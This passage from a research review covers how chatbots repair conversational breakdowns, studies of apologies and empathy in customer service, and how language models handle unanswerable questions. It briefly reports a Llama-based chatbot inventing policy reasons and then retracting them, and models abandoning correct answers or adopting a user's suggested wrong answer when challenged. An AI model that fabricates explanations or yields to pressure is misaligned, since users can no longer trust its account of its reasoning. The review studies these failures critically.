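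The same three people therefore co-authored work supporting both positions. The preference data are valid whichever position is right, because participants were choosing between pieces of text. The objection matters more for design, because users' liking for an apology is a poor reason to provide it if it misleads them about who is responsible for an error. Most participants did not seem to be misled on reflection. About two-thirds of their comments on the subject said that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions. But Magnus and colleagues point out that what people believe on reflection may not determine how they react during a conversation.

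Their argument also suggests another reading of the main result. People who chose explanatory apologies may have wanted the explanation and cared little about "I'm sorry", since an explanation is a statement about the world and can be useful even if the apology attached to it is empty. The experiment cannot test this reading because the chatbot never explains an error without apologising.

Such an explanation also has to be true. The researchers wrote the explanations in the scripts, but a real chatbot may make one up. In one of Magnus and colleagues' examples, a chatbot running Meta's Llama model said it could not provide links because of copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source. When the user objected, it withdrew both reasons and said it had no insight into the policy.

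Magnus and colleagues accept that apologies could become informative if a chatbot apologised more for more serious errors, declined to apologise when it was right, and credibly signalled that it would avoid the error in future. Current models don't yet meet these conditions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that 58.7% of apologetic replies to a user's challenge still maintained the disputed claim. In strategic games between language-model agents, *From Apology to Action* (2026) found that an apology was limited evidence of whether the agent would then cooperate. *Who's Sorry Now* calls for "a meaningful commitment to improvement" after biased behaviour, but none of the apologies it tested includes such a commitment, so the experiment can't show whether people would value or believe one.

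### When empathy backfires

Choosing an apology for Alice differs from receiving one from a company's chatbot that has just failed. In *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) proposed that a chatbot should seem warmer when it sympathises with a customer's bad experience of a product or service, but less competent when it sympathises over its own failure. They called the support from their laboratory experiments "suggestive".

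The same three researchers later published "Bots with Empathy" in *MIS Quarterly*, an information-systems journal. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), they ran three experiments, and some participants used a live chatbot built on a large language model. When the chatbot acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, it often provoked reactance, a hostile response to feeling that something threatens one's control or crosses a boundary. Customers then judged the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service. The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) adds that empathy from human employees still helped. Like the players in Ashktorab's word game, these customers judged a machine differently from a person.

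This seems to conflict with the 2025 experiment, in which people preferred empathic apologies to rote ones for two of the three errors. But the apologies in that experiment mostly described the error's possible consequences, and the chatbot never claimed to share Alice's feelings. Participants also chose between pairs of apologies, so they could prefer the warmer one even if both made the chatbot look less competent.

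Other evidence points the opposite way. In *No Hard Feelings*, Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues had 394 people talk to a banking voice assistant that was either empathic or not, and that either failed or worked properly. They found that empathy increased satisfaction and reduced verbal aggression, and that it helped most when the service failed. They suggest this is because empathy makes people perceive a mind in the assistant, which makes it feel more like a social partner. In the *MIS Quarterly* experiments, by contrast, customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise their emotions.

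*No Hard Feelings* has four authors, one of whom works for Hume AI, whose empathic voice interface the assistant used, so an independent replication would be valuable. The use of speech may also matter, because a voice can convey sympathy through its tone. A text chatbot has to put sympathy into words, and a customer may find an explicit claim to share their frustration harder to accept.

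## Later tests of the findings and their use in design

The 2019 ranking came from people choosing between scripted conversations, so it might not hold for other measures or for real conversations. Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023) checked both possibilities in *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*. They first examined what a working customer-service chatbot did after breakdowns, then asked people to rate three of its repairs.

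### What a working chatbot did

The researchers sampled 100 Dutch conversations from the first half of 2021 between travellers and a public transport organisation's chatbot, and found a breakdown in 69. This rate is probably higher than usual because they excluded conversations that travellers abandoned right after the greeting. They cite earlier research that found errors in 38% of chatbot conversations.

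The most common error related to content was that the customer had typed too much. One person described a friend's symptoms and a pending test before asking to move a ticket to the next day. The chatbot made 117 repairs in the 69 conversations:

| Repair | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 57 | 48.7% |
| Repeat | 31 | 26.5% |
| Top response | 13 | 11.1% |
| Options | 8 | 6.8% |
| Apology | 8 | 6.8% |

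Options, the favourite repair strategy in 2019, was one of the rarest. Braggaar and colleagues suggest that Defer and Repeat are easier to build, because Options requires developers to check the list of options every time they update the chatbot.

The labels match the 2019 strategies only loosely. In the Top response example, the chatbot says it thinks the question is about bicycle storage and asks what the customer wants to know, which is closer to Confirmation. In the Options example, it offers a single button. One researcher labelled all the conversations, so nobody checked whether a second person would have labelled them the same way. The large share for Defer is more reliable, although the chatbot often only offered a handover ("Shall I redirect you to my colleague?"), which the customer could refuse.

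### Trust, brand and preference

In the experiment, 150 Dutch speakers looked at screenshots of invented conversations. Each person saw three repairs, Repeat, Options and Defer, all after the same type of error. They rated the repairs on seven-point scales and then ranked them.

| Repair | Satisfaction | Trust in the chatbot | Attitude to the brand | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 5.73 | 5.57 | 5.62 | 41.3% |
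| Options | 5.61 | 5.28 | 5.12 | 42.0% |
| Repeat | 5.51 | 5.02 | 4.81 | 16.7% |

Defer did best on trust and brand attitude, followed by Options and then Repeat, and all these differences were statistically significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.131). When people ranked the repairs directly, Defer and Options tied.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. One of the trust items was "I believe that this chatbot is honest", and people have a reason to agree when a chatbot says it can't help and transfers them to an employee. Brand attitude concerns the company, which looks better if its staff step in. Neither scale measures speed or effort. People who rank repairs or choose between scripts can consider both, and participants said the wait was a major disadvantage of Defer.

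*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) asked 400 people about a recent experience with a chatbot or a human agent. Their accounts suggested that human agents resolve requests much more reliably than chatbots, but that customers usually wait longer to reach one. A script in which the human colleague appears in the next message shows the benefit of a handover but leaves out most of the wait, which is hard to judge from a screenshot.

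The result for Defer still differs from the 2019 result, when Defer ranked last in conversations that ended well. All of Braggaar and colleagues' conversations also ended well, but some of their customers had problems that rewording could not easily fix, including a question the chatbot had not been trained to answer. Participants also wrote that they preferred a handover for complex questions.

When the researchers added age to the analysis, the difference in trust between repairs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.364), and they advise caution. Age differences between groups can't explain the original result, because every participant rated all three repairs. The repairs may affect younger and older people differently. The change could also be a statistical artefact, because an analysis that doesn't centre ages on their average may test the difference for a person aged zero.

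Braggaar and colleagues had expected Defer to help most after an overlong message, but found no sign that the best repair depended on the error. This is weak evidence that one repair suits all errors, because only 50 people saw each type of error and each type came with its own topic (a cancelled subscription, a refund or an invoice).

### Repairs in live conversations

Rios (2022), in *Investigating User Experience of Chatbot Repair Strategies in Simple Versus Complex Tasks*, had 30 Arizona State University students chat with what appeared to be an internet provider's chatbot, while an experimenter sent its replies from a script. The script included two breakdowns in a simple task and four in a complex one. Each student encountered only one repair strategy, then rated the chatbot's usability and usefulness and their own satisfaction.

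Options averaged 4.46, Repeat 4.39 and Confirmation 4.07, with no significant difference (p = 0.968). The study was too small to test the 2019 ranking, so this result does not contradict it. Rios had calculated that detecting even a large effect would require 70 participants. With ten people per repair, the 0.39-point gap between Options and Confirmation has a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points.

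The task also removed much of what people had liked about Options. Students could copy their answers from an information sheet, so clicking an option saved little typing. Some lists contained home addresses the students might have entered, which helps when a chatbot misreads an address but not when it misunderstands a request.

*Troubleshooting Conversations*, a 2024 experiment, supports the 2019 result more clearly. It compared asking the user to rephrase, suggesting what the user might have meant, and being polite. Suggestions made the chatbot seem more accurate and likeable.

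None of these studies shows whether a repair helps real customers get what they came for. Ulrich Gnewuch and Fabian Reinkemeier tested this in a randomised field experiment, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2026. They used a major insurer's customer-service chatbot, according to the University of Passau's *New Publication in MISQ on the Design of Chatbot Interactions*. They argue that most chatbots leave either the customer or the chatbot to fix a breakdown alone, which turns the conversation into a guessing game. In their design, the two work on the repair together. The design builds on a theory also used in the 2019 paper, that people in conversation try to keep their combined effort low.

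Gnewuch and Reinkemeier conclude that collaborative repair can resolve more breakdowns and reduce the harm breakdowns do to customers' experience. This is the most relevant evidence so far for the idea behind assisted self-repair. The 2019 experiment could measure only how much people liked such help, not whether it worked. But their field experiment tested a new design, so it doesn't show that highlighting keywords would have the same effect.

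The same two researchers had earlier studied why breakdowns happen. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch (2022), in *Designing Repair Strategies for Chatbots*, grouped the messages that came before breakdowns in insurance customer service and found four types:

- long messages that run over several sentences
- very specific questions, often outside what the chatbot can handle
- messages too short to show what the customer wants
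- messages with typing errors or unknown words

A chatbot that could identify the type of breakdown could choose a repair to match. Out-of-Vocabulary works well for breakdowns caused by an unknown word, since it points to that word. If a question were outside the chatbot's range, every item on a list of options would be wrong, and a human agent would be more useful.

Explanations may also need to come with action. Benner, Janson and Tan (2025), in *Less is More or More is Better*, compared a chatbot that explained the breakdown with one that acted to fix it. Action improved people's view of both the recovery and the service, while explanation alone had little effect. In Ashktorab's 2019 study, too, the most popular explanation showed users which word to replace.

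### How researchers and designers have used the strategies

The 2019 paper has most clearly influenced how other researchers describe and test repairs. Braggaar and colleagues used its categories to label real conversations, and Rios modelled the simulated chatbot's language on its scripts. *Chatbot with Resilience* (2024) studied how three of the 2019 paper's strategies (Top response, Confirmation and Keyword Confirmation) affected customer satisfaction.

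Benner, Elshan and colleagues (2021), in *What do you mean*, included the paper in a review of research on recovery from breakdowns. They sorted the strategies in this research into six groups:

- Confirmation: the chatbot admits that it has failed, or ignores the failure and moves on.
- Information: it explains the problem or gives a help message.
- Disclosure: it tells users that it is a machine, or what it can and can't do.
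- Social: it apologises or offers compensation.
- Solve: it suggests one or more alternatives, or gives users a wording that works.
- Ask: it repeats its question or asks users to rephrase.

The review's terms can mislead readers who know the 2019 paper. In the review, "Confirmation" covers a plain "I don't understand", but in the 2019 paper it meant checking a guess with the user. The review places Options under Solve and Repeat under Ask.

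The review found that research on breakdowns rarely discussed handover to a person, even though many companies relied on it, and proposes adding it to the six groups. The 2019 experiment was an exception because it included Defer. The review also considers handover unsuitable when a chatbot has misunderstood a request without detecting the error, and the 2019 strategies have the same limit.

The paper's influence on commercial chatbots is harder to establish. A product that lists likely requests after an unclear message resembles Options, but its designers may not have read the paper, because only the three explanation strategies were the paper's own designs. Practice could also differ widely from what participants preferred. Two years after the paper appeared, the transport chatbot still asked customers to rephrase about four times as often as it gave them options.

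### Which strategies carry over to language models

A large language model has no list of intents, but it can still guess, ask, suggest or hand over. Most of the eight strategies therefore have a rough counterpart:

| 2019 strategy | Closest behaviour of a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Top response | Answers according to its best guess | No intent score marks the guess as doubtful |
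| Repeat | Asks the user to rephrase | Less often necessary, because the model can respond to almost any wording |
| Confirmation | Restates the request or asks for approval before acting | It can check a whole plan, not just one intent |
| Options | Writes out several interpretations or solutions | It may offer something it can't do |
| Defer | Hands the task to a person | The person may be the user, not a member of staff |
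| Out-of-Vocabulary | Points out missing or contradictory information | The problem is seldom a single unknown word |
| Keyword Highlight and Keyword Confirmation | No close counterpart | Both showed which words had led the classifier to an intent |

A language model can generate an explanation of how it interpreted a message, which serves part of the same purpose as the two keyword designs. But it generates that explanation the same way it generates any other answer, whereas the keyword designs took their words from the classifier's calculation.

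In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how five language models handle flawed questions. They used 2,511 answerable mathematical questions and 2,600 unanswerable ones, such as how many crayons a girl has if she places −6 of them in each of 16 rows.

The models usually behaved like Top response. None recognised more than 45% of the unanswerable questions as such, and they gave a number for most of the rest. They often mentioned the problem but still gave a wrong answer, from 42% of the time for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These two percentages are approximate because the program that detected such mentions was only 75% accurate.

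The researchers then questioned every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or suggested that it should be 36, which was always wrong. These resemble the prompts that Schegloff and colleagues heard from listeners in everyday talk, but the models responded to them unreliably:

- GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept at least 97% of their correct answers to the answerable questions, but also more than 70% of their wrong ones.
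- A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers to these questions, but gave up 31–43% of its correct ones.
- Mistral-7B kept 92% of its correct answers when asked about the specific answer, but only about 63% when asked either of the other questions.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers. On the unanswerable questions, however, it adopted the suggested 36 in 1,127 cases.

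Some of these figures are uncertain. The strongest models made few mistakes on the answerable questions, so Claude's results for wrong answers rest on only about 50 cases. The paper's appendix gives DeepSeek an accuracy of 37% after the follow-up questions, although the rates above imply about 62%. All five models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

The results nevertheless show a problem that users of the 2019 chatbots didn't have. Those users could reword a request and see whether the new response fitted. When someone asks a language model "Are you sure?" and the answer changes, they can't tell whether the change corrects a mistake or was only prompted by the question. An unchanged answer may still be wrong.

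### Who does the repairing now

Users seem willing to do the work of repair. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. They found friction in 49.7% of the conversations, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of those, or about 39% of all conversations.

Friction is a broader category than breakdown, because Shao and colleagues include friction that leads to clarification, refinement or learning. They trace it to failures on both sides of the conversation. The 78.7% figure counts attempts at recovery, and the strategies varied in how well they worked. A language model did the labelling. The researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels on only ten conversations for each label, so its accuracy on other conversations is uncertain.

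The 2019 paper recommended that chatbots learn how users want them to deal with problems, which could spare users some effort. *Why Bother Me Again* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants can do this. Its benchmark covers 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave. One is whether an assistant that can't complete a task should try a workaround or explain the failure and hand the task back. The benchmark paper cites the 2019 paper and three other studies as a basis for this preference. The second option resembles Defer, except that the user takes over instead of a human agent.

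Four simulated users, modelled on television characters, revealed their preferences through their reactions over 99 sessions. Each could want different behaviour from an assistant at work and in private life. Assistants with no memory of these sessions chose the preferred behaviour 49.6% of the time, barely above the 45.2% expected from random choice. Three systems that searched stored conversations for relevant passages did no better. A system that kept a running file of notes reached 59.2%, but it often applied a work preference to private life or the reverse.

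When Li and colleagues told the assistants the right preference directly, the assistants almost always selected it but did not always act on it. They had particular trouble with users who wanted them to ask for missing information before starting a task. They mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions.
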